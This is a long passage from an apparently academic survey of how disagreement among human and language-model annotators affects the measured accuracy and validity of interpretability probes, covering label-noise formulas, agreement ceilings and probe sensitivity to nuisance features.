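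Bias and interpretation are easy to confuse. Suppose two annotators think sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it and marks "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive. That annotator is biased, judged by their own standard. An annotator who notices the sarcasm but considers it harmless has a different interpretation.

The paper applies the framework to the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues. In its most useful model, annotator $k$ judges whether annotator $i$'s explained label for item $j$ makes sense. The log-odds of acceptance are

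$$\alpha + a_i + b_k + c_j + d_{ik}$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is how acceptable $i$'s labels are in general, $b_k$ is how lenient $k$ is, $c_j$ is how easy the item is, and $d_{ik}$ is how well $i$'s and $k$'s interpretations fit together. The variance of each term shows how much it matters. If annotators share one truth and differ only because some items are hard, the variance of $c_j$ should be far larger than the others. If they hold individual truths, the variances of $a_i$ and $d_{ik}$ should be far larger than that of $c_j$.

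| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge's leniency ($b_k$) | 1.16 |
| Item ($c_j$) | 0.94 |
| Fit between a pair of annotators ($d_{ik}$) | 0.23 |
| Annotator who gave the label ($a_i$) | 0.02 |

The paper concludes that individual truths describe these data better, but the results match neither pattern. The variance for items is large, and the variance for leniency is the largest. A strict annotator who rejects weak explanations for every label may still interpret the texts the same way as everyone else. The variance for pairs is better evidence of different interpretations, but it is only a quarter of the variance for items. These estimates rest on four annotators, so another four might give quite different values for everything except the items.

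The estimate of situational noise is even weaker, because it should come from people labelling the same item again, which these annotators never did. Instead, the paper scores each label twice, once against the consensus label and once taking the explanation into account, and treats the two scores as repeated trials. The resulting variance reflects the difference between the scoring rules at least as much as it reflects fatigue or distraction.

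To separate all four parts, a dataset would need many annotators to label the same items, relabel some of them later, and review their own and each other's reasons. With an ordinary dataset, in which several people label each item once, a researcher can still estimate how much items and annotators vary, but can't separate differing interpretations from situational noise, because a single unusual label could come from either. Two annotators who reliably agree may share a view of the text, or they may both rely on a shortcut such as counting the words two sentences have in common.

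### Reconstructing an annotator's policy

Oesterling and colleagues use methods from interpretability research to look for annotators' standards in their labels. For each annotator, they build a small model that predicts that annotator's safety labels from a list of concepts present in the text.

Researchers first had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and replies with safety labels. They merged similar entries into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", and marked which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights of the concepts in a text. The other learns rules that label a text unsafe if it contains certain combinations of concepts. Because every annotator's model uses the same concepts, a researcher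 can compare two models and list the rules found in only one of them.

The method passed three checks, with mixed results. The first tested whether the small models could predict the labels that five language models had given to replies about drugs and weapons. The small models were right 71% to 83% of the time, but the rule-based version caught only 47% to 78% of the replies that an annotator had called unsafe. In the second, Oesterling and colleagues told one GPT-4o annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method identified this difference. In the third, they edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a small model relied on and checked whether the annotator also changed its label. The annotator and the small model gave the same label to most of the edited texts, though some edits only added a disclaimer.

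In the drugs and weapons category of BeaverTails, every pair of language-model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples, even when both models came from the same family. BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines, so unclear instructions probably caused some of these conflicts. Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset. They assume that people disagree at least as much as models do, and that disagreement is as common in other topics as in drugs and weapons.

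These conflict rates also limit what a comparison of two small models can show. The small models mispredict 17% to 29% of labels, more than most pairs of annotators disagree on. A rule found in only one model may be a fitting error, so a researcher should check it against items the two annotators actually labeled differently.

In the DICES dataset, 123 people rated the safety of replies in each of 350 conversations. Comparing individual raters with experts showed that some had misread the task. They marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the model's reply was fine. Others objected when a model changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the instructions didn't settle either case. If a probe for unsafe replies is trained on a majority vote of such labels, part of its score could come from the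 user's message.

Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation the model suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters tended to call this unsafe while those with a high school education or less called it safe. The method shows which features of a text go with such a split, but as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show why people disagree. The college-educated raters might consider the advice riskier, or hold models to a stricter rule about medical advice.

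### What language-model annotators can reveal

Language models are cheap enough to label every item several times, so their disagreements would be useful if they showed which items people disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and the three human coders answered the same yes-or-no question about each text, using the same instructions. For each text, the researchers calculated the probability that two randomly drawn model answers would differ, which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

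In the seven studies where people agreed most, this probability averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that split them. In the other seven, it averaged 0.085 and 0.239. The models therefore disagreed more on the texts that split the three people, as did the 165 crowd workers in the study.

Still, a value of 0.25 is about what 13 models produce when they split 11 to 2, so on a typical text that divided the people, most of the models agreed. A researcher who sends only the texts that divide the models for human review will miss many that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues advise first coding a random sample by hand, which would reveal some of these missed texts, and then using disagreement between models to choose more texts.

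The coders had no training or practice round, and alpha between them was below 0.4 in half of the studies. Most models agreed with these untrained coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but a trained team might have agreed with each other more than with the models.

In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion for natural language inference. They gave models the original instructions for human annotators and treated each generated answer as a separate participant. To get varied answers, they changed the generation settings, used models of different sizes from one family, and pooled answers from different models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they also had distinctive judgements and patterns of disagreement. The models' explanations were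 longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues advise against using models as drop-in replacements for human annotators.

The two studies are compatible, because finding texts that are likely to be contested is easier than reproducing how people divide over them. Models may sometimes fail even at the easier task. For emotion labels, Inoshita and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the variation in small models' answers and human disagreement. Asking a model to answer as a person of a certain age or background doesn't solve the problem. Xu and Jurgens report that such descriptions explain little of the variation in people's labels and can lead models to reproduce stereotypes.

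Models are useful for testing annotation instructions. If several capable models apply a rule in different ways, the rule probably has a gap, and a researcher can fix the rule before paying people to apply it. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that the rule is clear, because they may all fill a gap with the same assumption.

### Error, information or ambiguity

Researchers who accept these causes still disagree about what to do with the labels. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes researchers who try to resolve annotators' disagreement from those who embrace it.

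The first camp takes a majority vote or discards items with low agreement. The case for this is strongest when a question has one answer, such as whether "learn" is a verb, or when someone has to act on the label, as when a fact-checking system must decide whether to flag a statement. Some disagreement is plainly error, as when annotators decide that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. But in a majority vote, annotators who don't know the subject can outnumber the few who do. Discarding contested items wastes data, and Plank cites a study in which training only on high-agreement items made performance worse.

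Plank belongs to the second camp and uses "human label variation" for disagreement in which more than one label is plausible. One study of natural language inference found such variation in at least 20% of its items. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites the same study as finding that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. Persistence alone is weak evidence that more than one label is plausible, since a steady rate of slips would also persist. Large splits, such as the even one over the parachute item described earlier, are better evidence.

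If both labels are defensible, keeping the share of annotators who chose each one preserves information that a majority vote discards. But the share doesn't show why annotators disagreed. A 70–30 split could come from a sentence with two meanings, a gap in the instructions, or annotators using different thresholds. Jiang and de Marneffe found all three causes in one dataset and question whether predicting the full distribution is the best response.

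Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue for identifying ambiguity. For example, "John doesn't know Mary" contradicts "John likes Mary" if John is her friend, but not if he admires her from afar, as he might a celebrity. Jayaweera and Dorr propose a system that detects the ambiguity, writes out both readings and labels each one separately. Each reading then has a clear answer, and the two readings explain why the annotators disagreed.

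They concede that no established method separates ambiguity in a text from unclear instructions or annotators' habits, and that researchers lack datasets labelled for ambiguity. Such datasets may be hard to create, because the two researchers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study agreed little about which items were ambiguous. The proposal also suits some labels better than others. Writing out the readings of "You're being ridiculous" would not settle whether it is offensive, because the people who disagree about that already understand the sentence the same way.

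Where ambiguity remains, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 300 of 1,000 comments are clearly toxic and another 100 could reasonably be labeled either way, the toxic share is between 30% and 40%. Someone has to judge which comments are ambiguous, and the range will be too narrow if they miss some.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that disagreement is either signal or noise. That seems the most defensible starting point for a researcher who has not yet run any of the tests, but it is only possible if the individual labels have been kept. Plank urges dataset creators to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

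## How disagreement changes a probe's score

Annotators' mistakes can make a probe's measured accuracy too low or too high. When the mistakes are random, a good probe does not repeat them, so some of its correct answers are marked wrong. A probe can also learn mistakes that follow a pattern, and the errors it repeats are then marked correct.

### Random mistakes

Suppose each comment is either toxic or not, and each annotator mislabels a comment with probability $e$. Whether an annotator makes a mistake does not depend on the comment, on the other annotators or on the probe. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

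$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A researcher can observe the agreement rate $A$ but not $e$. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

In the opening example $A$ is 0.80, so $e$ is about 0.113. Each annotator labels about 89% of the comments correctly, but they agree on only 80%, because a mistake by either of them usually produces a disagreement.

Let $p$ be the probe's true accuracy. The probe matches an annotator when both are right, with probability $p(1-e)$, or when both are wrong, with probability $(1-p)e$. Adding these gives its measured accuracy:

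$$m = e + p(1-2e)$$

If two annotators agree on 80% of comments, a probe that is right about 95% of comments scores about 85% against one annotator's labels. That is ten points below its true accuracy but still above the agreement rate. Even a perfect probe would score only 88.7%.

A majority vote reduces the loss. With three annotators, the vote is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens with probability $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$, or about 3.5%. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) gives the general formula for any odd number of annotators. It also found that methods that estimate each annotator's reliability often produce fewer wrong labels than a simple vote.

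| Source of each gold label | Wrong gold labels | Score of a perfect probe | Score of a 95% accurate probe | True accuracy if the score is 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 11.3% | 88.7% | 84.9% | 99.1% |
| Majority of three | 3.5% | 96.5% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| Majority of five | 1.2% | 98.8% | 93.9% | 88.9% |

The 88% in the opening example could thus mean a true accuracy of 99% if one person labelled each comment, or 91% if three did. A researcher who doesn't know how many people labelled each comment can't correct the score. The 99% should also raise suspicion, because a mistake in the assumptions is more likely than a nearly perfect toxicity probe.

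The correction deals only with errors in the test labels. Errors in the training labels can make the probe itself worse, and the correction doesn't undo this because $p$ is the accuracy of the probe as trained. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured this effect for a text classifier that picks one of several options for a message. They replaced some of its 2,818 training labels with random wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. Wrong labels on 10% of the training examples made no detectable difference, while 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and 40% by 8.7 points. They retrained the whole network and ran each noise level only once, so these figures are a rough guide for probes.

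### Comparing layers and models

Interpretability researchers often care less about one score than about which layer or model has the higher one. If the two probes face the same test labels, the added $e$ cancels and the measured gap is

$$m_1 - m_2 = (1-2e)(p_1 - p_2)$$

When $e$ is 0.113, the factor $1-2e$ is 0.77, so a true gap of 10 points between two probes appears as about 7.7. It would appear as 9.3 if the labels came from a majority vote of three annotators. Random mistakes make a real difference easier to miss, though they don't favour the worse probe on average.

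When the two classes are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa equals $2A-1$, which is $(1-2e)^2$, so the factor is the square root of kappa. This shortcut fails for rare labels. If 10% of comments are toxic and annotators each mislabel 11.3% of all comments, kappa drops to 0.35 and its square root to 0.59, but the gap is still multiplied by 0.77. With unbalanced classes, a researcher should calculate the factor from percentage agreement.

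A smaller gap takes more test items to detect. Suppose one probe is 90% accurate and another 80%, and their predictions differ on 20% of comments. The better probe is right on three quarters of those. Label errors sometimes make the wrong probe look correct, so the better one appears to be right on only 69% of them, although the predictions differ just as often. The researcher then needs about 1.7 times as many comments as with perfect labels to tell the probes apart equally reliably. For small gaps and balanced classes, the multiplier is close to 1 divided by kappa. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many imperfectly labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

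A researcher with a fixed budget must choose between labelling more comments and getting more labels for each. In the same example, a vote of three would require 1.2 times as many comments as perfect labels would, but 3.5 times as many labels, because each comment gets three. With one label per comment, the researcher would need 1.7 times as many labels, about half as many as with the vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved more generally, in *Don’t Label Twice*, that the best way to identify the better of two classifiers is to collect one label each for more items. This advice assumes that more items are available. The researcher also still needs more than one annotator to label a shared subset, because single labels alone don't provide an agreement rate.

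### Is agreement a ceiling?

Many researchers believe that no classifier can agree with annotators more than annotators agree with each other. The main hypothesis of Mozetič and colleagues' Twitter study was similar: agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. They measured both agreement and performance with alpha. The Polish classifier peaked at 0.54, just below the annotators' 0.57, and the Slovenian classifier peaked at 0.46, just below the annotators' 0.49. After that, more training data didn't improve either classifier.

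In some of Mozetič and colleagues' own results, the classifier outscored the annotators, contrary to their hypothesis. The Bulgarian classifier scored 0.38 and the annotators 0.37, and the German classifier outscored its annotators even with little training data. The classifier for tweets about Dow Jones companies slightly exceeded the annotators' 0.44. Mozetič and colleagues respond that agreement below 0.4 is a poor guide to how hard a task is, and that few of the Dow Jones tweets had two labels. But setting aside datasets with low agreement discards the cases most likely to contradict the hypothesis.

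Under the random-error model, the hypothesis fails whenever a probe is more accurate than an individual annotator. An annotator is in effect a probe with accuracy $1-e$ and scores $A$ against another annotator, so a more accurate probe scores above $A$. Measured by kappa, with balanced classes, a perfect probe would score 0.77 against annotators who score 0.60 against each other.

Real classifiers have scored higher than the agreement between their annotators. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of the claim that this agreement sets a ceiling on performance. They quote six papers that state the claim, but neither they nor a professional search service found any evidence cited for it. They did find 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored above annotator agreement, with a median score of 0.84 and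 a median agreement of 0.75. Because they searched for such cases deliberately, the 20 systems don't show how common the result is, but a few would be enough to refute a strict ceiling.

Spam filtering is a clearer case, because it is easier to establish whether an email is spam than what sentiment it expresses. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from user feedback contain more errors than the best filters make, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

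*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to find out when a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In the first simulation, each item is a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator is to label the item positive. Two annotators with the same rule each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. Over 100 runs, a simple model trained on their labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, who had 0.16 with each other. On F1, which combines how many of the positive labels are right with how many positives the model finds, the model scored 0.67 and the annotators 0.58. The model did better because it always predicted the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one.

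Agreement still predicted performance to some extent. Across the 100 runs, the correlation between the model's F1 and the annotators' F1 was 0.48. Richie and colleagues suggest that this correlation and the weakness of older models made the ceiling claim seem plausible.

Richie and colleagues made the conditions less favourable in their second experiment. The annotators varied in their thresholds for calling an item positive and in how consistently they chose, and the model sometimes lacked information that they used. The model beat the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations of these conditions. It mostly failed when it lacked important information or when its own answers were partly random. The researchers chose conditions that would produce both outcomes, so 46 out of 54 doesn't estimate how often real models succeed.

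The model learned a threshold between the two annotators' thresholds, so it agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. Widening the difference between their thresholds increased this lead. A probe's score can therefore exceed the agreement rate even when the probe follows a compromise that neither annotator would endorse.

The ceiling claim still appears in probing research. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish replies that annotators preferred from those they rejected. The probes reached about 60% on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Since reported annotator agreement is about 63%, they conclude that the probe "approaches the ceiling of human consistency".

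If the annotators' mistakes were random, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of 24.5%. A perfect probe would then score about 75%, and a probe that scores 60% would have a true accuracy of about 70%, so there would be plenty of room for improvement. People probably don't disagree at random about which reply is better, so 75% isn't a dependable limit either. Scoring above the 50% expected from guessing is evidence that the probe detects something about preferences, but how close it comes to 63% is not.

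Label accuracy is a better candidate for a ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for predicting whether a caller has finished speaking. A listener checked 197 clips, and the results suggest that about 97.1% of the test labels are correct. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not what limited its score. A score well above 97.1% would mean a model was reproducing the labels' errors. However, the researchers found three mistakes in the listener's 197 checks.

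Even when nobody can check the labels, a researcher can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved that annotators' average accuracy is at most roughly the square root of their average agreement, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The strict limit is somewhat higher for small groups of annotators. They treat a model's score against the combined labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. In the opening example, the annotators' accuracy could be as high as 89%, so a score of 88% doesn't show that the probe is more accurate than the average annotator.

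Treating the score as a lower bound also requires assuming that, when the gold label is wrong, the probe is at least as likely to choose the right label as any particular wrong one. With two labels, this means that a toxicity probe must be right on at least half of the comments whose gold label is wrong. A probe that has learned the annotators' mistakes will not meet this condition.

### Mistakes with a pattern

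Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments contain swearing between friends. Annotator A marks all 200 as toxic, annotator B marks none of them, and the two agree on the other 800. Their agreement rate is 80%, as before. The dataset uses A's labels, but the researcher wants to apply B's standard.

If a probe marks all 200 friendly comments as toxic and gets 680 of the other 800 right, it matches A on 880 comments and scores 88%. The random-error formula would correct this to 99%, but by the intended standard the probe is right on only 680 comments, or 68%.

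The formula fails because it assumes that the probe's mistakes are independent of the annotator's. If they are, an accurate probe usually loses a point for each label error. Here the probe makes the same mistakes as A, so it gains a point for each one. Neither the agreement rate nor the score distinguishes this probe from one that is 99% accurate. A majority vote wouldn't help either if most of the panel shared A's standard.

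Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, measured the effect in a simulation where they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items with one five-valued feature and five possible labels, then altered the labels to imitate a human annotator. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the altered items and scored it on the rest against both the altered labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of disagreement and eight strengths of the relationship between the feature and the label.

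When the simulated annotator made random mistakes, the network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, and the network could ignore the mistakes even when kappa was very low. When the annotator overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and below a certain kappa its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. If the relationship between the feature and the label was very strong, this happened below a kappa of about 0.55. For moderate and strong relationships, it happened at values researchers commonly accept, and for a weak one it could happen above 0.8.

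No agreement threshold guarantees that a probe's score is not inflated, because the probe may learn an annotator's habit of overusing a label. The risk is greatest when the true signal is weak, because the habit is then easier to learn. Probing studies may be especially exposed because they often look for properties that a model may represent only faintly. Overusing a label is a realistic mistake. In Reidsma and Carletta's example, annotators must decide whether "Yeah" in a conversation expresses agreement or only shows that someone is listening, and an annotator may habitually choose one.

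Patterned mistakes in the training labels also lower the score more than random ones. In another run, Khan and Misri changed each altered label to the wrong option that the undamaged models rated most plausible. Altering 20% of the labels this way lowered the score by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random changes. Real errors seem to have some of this pattern. When a second language model's answer differed from the gold answer, it matched that same wrong option in 16 of 33 cases.

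In their dataset, a language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer, then answered again without seeing that answer. The researchers dropped the message if the two answers differed. This check removes slips but not mistakes that the model makes both times.

More flexible corrections don't solve the problem. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) corrects estimates of whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. It gives each annotator separate false positive and false negative rates, so an annotator can be too strict or too lenient. But it assumes that, among items with the same true label, these rates don't vary with the model's score. In the swearing example, the rates do vary with the score, because swearing both raises the probe's score and causes A's mistakes.

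Whatever the pattern of disagreement, a probe's scores against two annotators can't differ by more than the rate at which the annotators disagree. If the probe scores 88% against A, and B disagrees with A on 20% of comments, the probe must score between 68% and 100% against B. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Structured Credal Learning*, where the largest disagreement between any two annotators limits how far a result can shift. The range is wide, but the swearing example reaches its lower end, so a researcher can't narrow it without knowing more about the disagreement.

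The range also applies only to similar texts. Venkatesh and colleagues show that a small change in the texts can greatly increase the effect of disagreement if the new texts contain more of what annotators disagree about. For example, gaming chat could contain far more friendly swearing than the news comments a toxicity probe was tested on.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the items on which two annotators disagree. If the mistakes are random, one annotator's label should be little help in predicting the other's. But the two annotators' labels on these items always differ, so an ordinary test of association will show some relationship even when the mistakes are random, and the researcher has to compare the result with a simulation. The test is useless when there are only two possible labels, because each annotator's label then determines the other's.

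When there are only two labels, the researcher can count how many disagreements run in each direction. If annotators A and B make random mistakes, the number of comments that only A calls toxic should be about the same as the number that only B does, however rare toxicity is. In the swearing example, all 200 disagreements run in one direction, which suggests a systematic difference. An even split is weaker evidence of random mistakes, because A might overreact to swearing as often as B overreacts to sarcasm. When the pattern is complicated, Reidsma and Carletta recommend simulating the suspected kind and amount of disagreement to see how much it would distort the score.

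### Testing only on agreed items

Researchers sometimes avoid disputed labels by testing only on items where the annotators agreed. How accurate the remaining labels are depends on what caused the disagreement. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and their mistakes are random, they are both wrong on only about three of the 900.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider a different cause in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009). They divide items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator flips a coin. If the two labels are equally common, two coin flips match half the time. The 100 disagreements therefore suggest about 200 hard items, about 100 of which are among the 900 agreed ones. Allowing for chance, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman can say with 95% confidence only that at most 13.8% of the agreed items are hard.

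Kappa is 0.8 in this example, which many researchers would take as a sign of good data. In the model, kappa estimates the share of easy items. To be confident that no more than 5% of the agreed items are coin flips, the researcher could accept at most 33 disagreements in 1,000 items, or a kappa of 0.93.

Requiring more people to agree is more practical. If a third annotator labels the same items, about 850 should remain unanimous, and the maximum share of coin flips among them falls to 7.7%. With five annotators and 660 unanimous items, the maximum is 5%, although kappa for the whole dataset would be only about 0.64. A dataset with mediocre agreement can therefore contain a large, reliable subset.

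Because the remaining coin flips add noise to the scores, a small difference between two probes may be due to chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that two classifiers that are equally good on easy items could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the 900, through luck on the hard ones. That figure comes from a very cautious bound, and the normal approximation, which they also mention, gives about 1.8%.

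This calculation assumes that neither probe can predict the coin flips, but hard items often resemble one another, and individual annotators may resolve them consistently. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a study in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's test labels than with another's. They recommend testing on the items annotators agree on and reporting an estimate of the noise that remains, though such a test doesn't measure how a probe performs on disputed items.

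### Estimating the limit from label distributions

A dataset with several labels per item allows a more direct estimate of how well any classifier could do. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment angry and 30% would call it sad. A classifier that must choose one label does best by predicting "angry", and a randomly chosen annotator will disagree with it 30% of the time. Averaging this minimum error over all items gives the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the dataset.

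Calculated this way, the best possible accuracy is never lower than the agreement rate. On the 70–30 comment, two randomly chosen annotators agree 58% of the time, while the best classifier matches a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time. With two labels and 80% agreement, the best accuracy against randomly chosen annotators is between 80% and 88.7%. It is 88.7% if every item is equally prone to random mistakes, and 80% only if people agree completely on some items and split evenly on the rest, as in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model.

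These limits hold only if each test label comes from an annotator chosen at random. If one person labels the whole test set consistently, a probe could in principle score 100%.

Researchers rarely know how people in general would split over an item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies how much this matters for GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.4 annotators per comment. The simplest method estimates the minimum error directly from the observed shares. But three annotators would be unanimous about the 70–30 comment 37% of the time, and the method would then estimate a minimum error of zero. On average it would estimate 21% instead of 30%, so it makes the task look easier than it is.

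Inoshita therefore compares several estimators. One raises its estimate to account for labels that a small sample is likely to miss. Another uses information from similar comments, such as which emotions people tend to confuse. Inoshita also uses Fano's inequality, which converts the spread of the labels into a lower bound on the error. With more than two labels, this bound is usually much lower than the exact minimum error. For the 70–30 comment and a choice of seven emotions, it shows only that the error is at least about 13%, so Inoshita reports it alongside the exact calculation and does not rely on it.

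Some disagreement also comes from carelessness rather than ambiguity in the comment. To allow for this, Inoshita assumes that each annotator sometimes ignores the comment and picks a label at random, and estimates how often. Inoshita also splits each comment's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the limit and the other's to score the classifier. Without the split, the estimate would fit chance variation in the same labels used to score the classifier.

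Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and tested a widely used classifier, which was wrong 38.8% of the time. The minimum error was 25.8% when estimated from the observed shares, 39.1% after the upward correction, and 15.0% under the most cautious estimate, which removes random labels and uses only one group of annotators. Depending on the estimator, between 38% and 103% of the classifier's error was unavoidable, which leaves it either a great deal of room to improve or none. Values above 100% are impossible, so Inoshita treats them as a sign that the estimated minimum is wrong or that the classifier has seen the test labels, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

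Because the answer depends so heavily on the method, Inoshita set a rule for claims about how close a classifier is to the limit. Such a claim must hold for the most cautious estimator, at the cautious end of its 95% confidence interval, whether the emotions are grouped into seven classes or four. Otherwise the paper reports only a range. The claim that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable met this standard. The claim that the classifier had reached the limit did not, although some of the estimators supported it.

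The same pattern appeared for offensiveness, which is closer to the labels that toxicity probes use. Disagreement among annotators accounted for 41% of a classifier's error by the cautious estimate and 62% to 64% by the other estimators. That classifier was not trained on the dataset, so a better one would make fewer errors, and a larger share of them would be unavoidable.

Inoshita's limits apply to one group of annotators, one set of instructions and the text those annotators saw. A model that also had the rest of the conversation could exceed these limits without contradicting them. The noise model also accounts only for random carelessness. If annotators share a mistaken habit, the method treats the resulting labels as what people really think, and a classifier that learns the habit scores higher for it.

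More labels per item would narrow the range. The estimates are about 10 points apart for GoEmotions in four classes, but only about 5 points apart for BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with about 8.5 annotators per item. To show that one layer's probe beats another's, a researcher should therefore spend the annotation budget on labeling more items once each, but showing that a probe is close to the limit requires many labels per item.

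## What an accurate probe measures when the label is contested

A probe that predicts toxicity labels almost perfectly may still respond to something other than toxicity, because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each item falls, and AUROC only on how the score ranks the items. The construct is the property the label names, and construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that property. A nuisance is an attribute other than the construct that may correlate with it and influence the score.

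In Klein's example from the opening section, the scores *T* and *T* + 0.5*N* separate toxic comments from the rest equally well, but swearing (*N*) raises only the second. The same is true of *T* + *aN* for any *a* between 0 and 1. More test items of the same kind would not reveal the difference. To find it, the researcher has to compare items with the same *T* but different *N*, or edit *N* alone.

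When people disagree about the label, they may also disagree about what counts as a nuisance. For example, swearing between friends is a nuisance to annotators who consider it harmless, but part of the construct to those who consider it toxic. A researcher therefore has to choose a standard for the label before testing a probe's validity.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

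Klein tested how much this matters on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of target and nuisance. For each model and pair, Klein fitted 70 linear probes of standard kinds, varying the layer and the fitting method. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training data. For example, 90% of the reviews that praised a restaurant's service also praised its food, and 90% of those that criticised the service also criticised the food.

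Klein then ran the probes on edited texts in which only the nuisance was meant to change. Crowd workers had rewritten the restaurant reviews, and a language model edited the other texts, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography, replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation, or turning "Would recommend" into "I would recommend". Sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class would.

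The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
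| Negative product review | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

On the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Yet the most sensitive of these 65 responded to gender more than four times as strongly as the least sensitive. Among a wider group of fairly accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings, so a researcher can't use accuracy to guess sensitivity. Checking that a probe responds to its target doesn't help either, because all of the most accurate service probes responded strongly to edits that changed the opinion of the service, regardless of how strongly they responded to food.

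The sensitivity came mainly from the training data. In ordinary product reviews, negation is more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). When Klein made each feature match sentiment 90% of the time, the typical probe became more sensitive to first-person wording (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). A nuisance feature can therefore affect a probe even without a natural connection to the target.

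When the nuisance matched the target only half the time, the average effect mostly disappeared. It was within 0.08 of zero for all the most accurate probes on the biographies and product reviews, but reached 0.28 for some restaurant probes on Qwen. Shifts in opposite directions also partly cancelled in the average. The typical restaurant probe on Qwen had an average shift of 0.07, but the average size of the shift, ignoring direction, was 0.25. Replacing neutral words with synonyms produced shifts of about 0.06, though those edits were smaller.

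Balancing the training data can't remove a nuisance variable that the annotators built into the labels. If they marked every comment with a swear word as toxic, the dataset has no comments with swearing labeled non-toxic to balance against the toxic ones, so the researcher would need new labels.

If the labels allow it, a researcher can choose between probes by testing them on items where the target and the nuisance conflict, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, choosing the most accurate probe gave an average sensitivity of 0.69, while choosing the probe that did best on the conflicting items gave 0.54. Adding probes from which Klein had removed the estimated nuisance direction lowered it to 0.34. Neither choice reduced AUROC by more than about 0.01.

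Klein also ran a supplementary test on toxicity. In the training data, toxic comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and non-toxic comments usually did not. The most accurate probes had an AUROC of about 0.93 on data with the same pattern. But more often than not, they gave a higher toxicity score to a non-toxic comment that mentioned one of these groups than to a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

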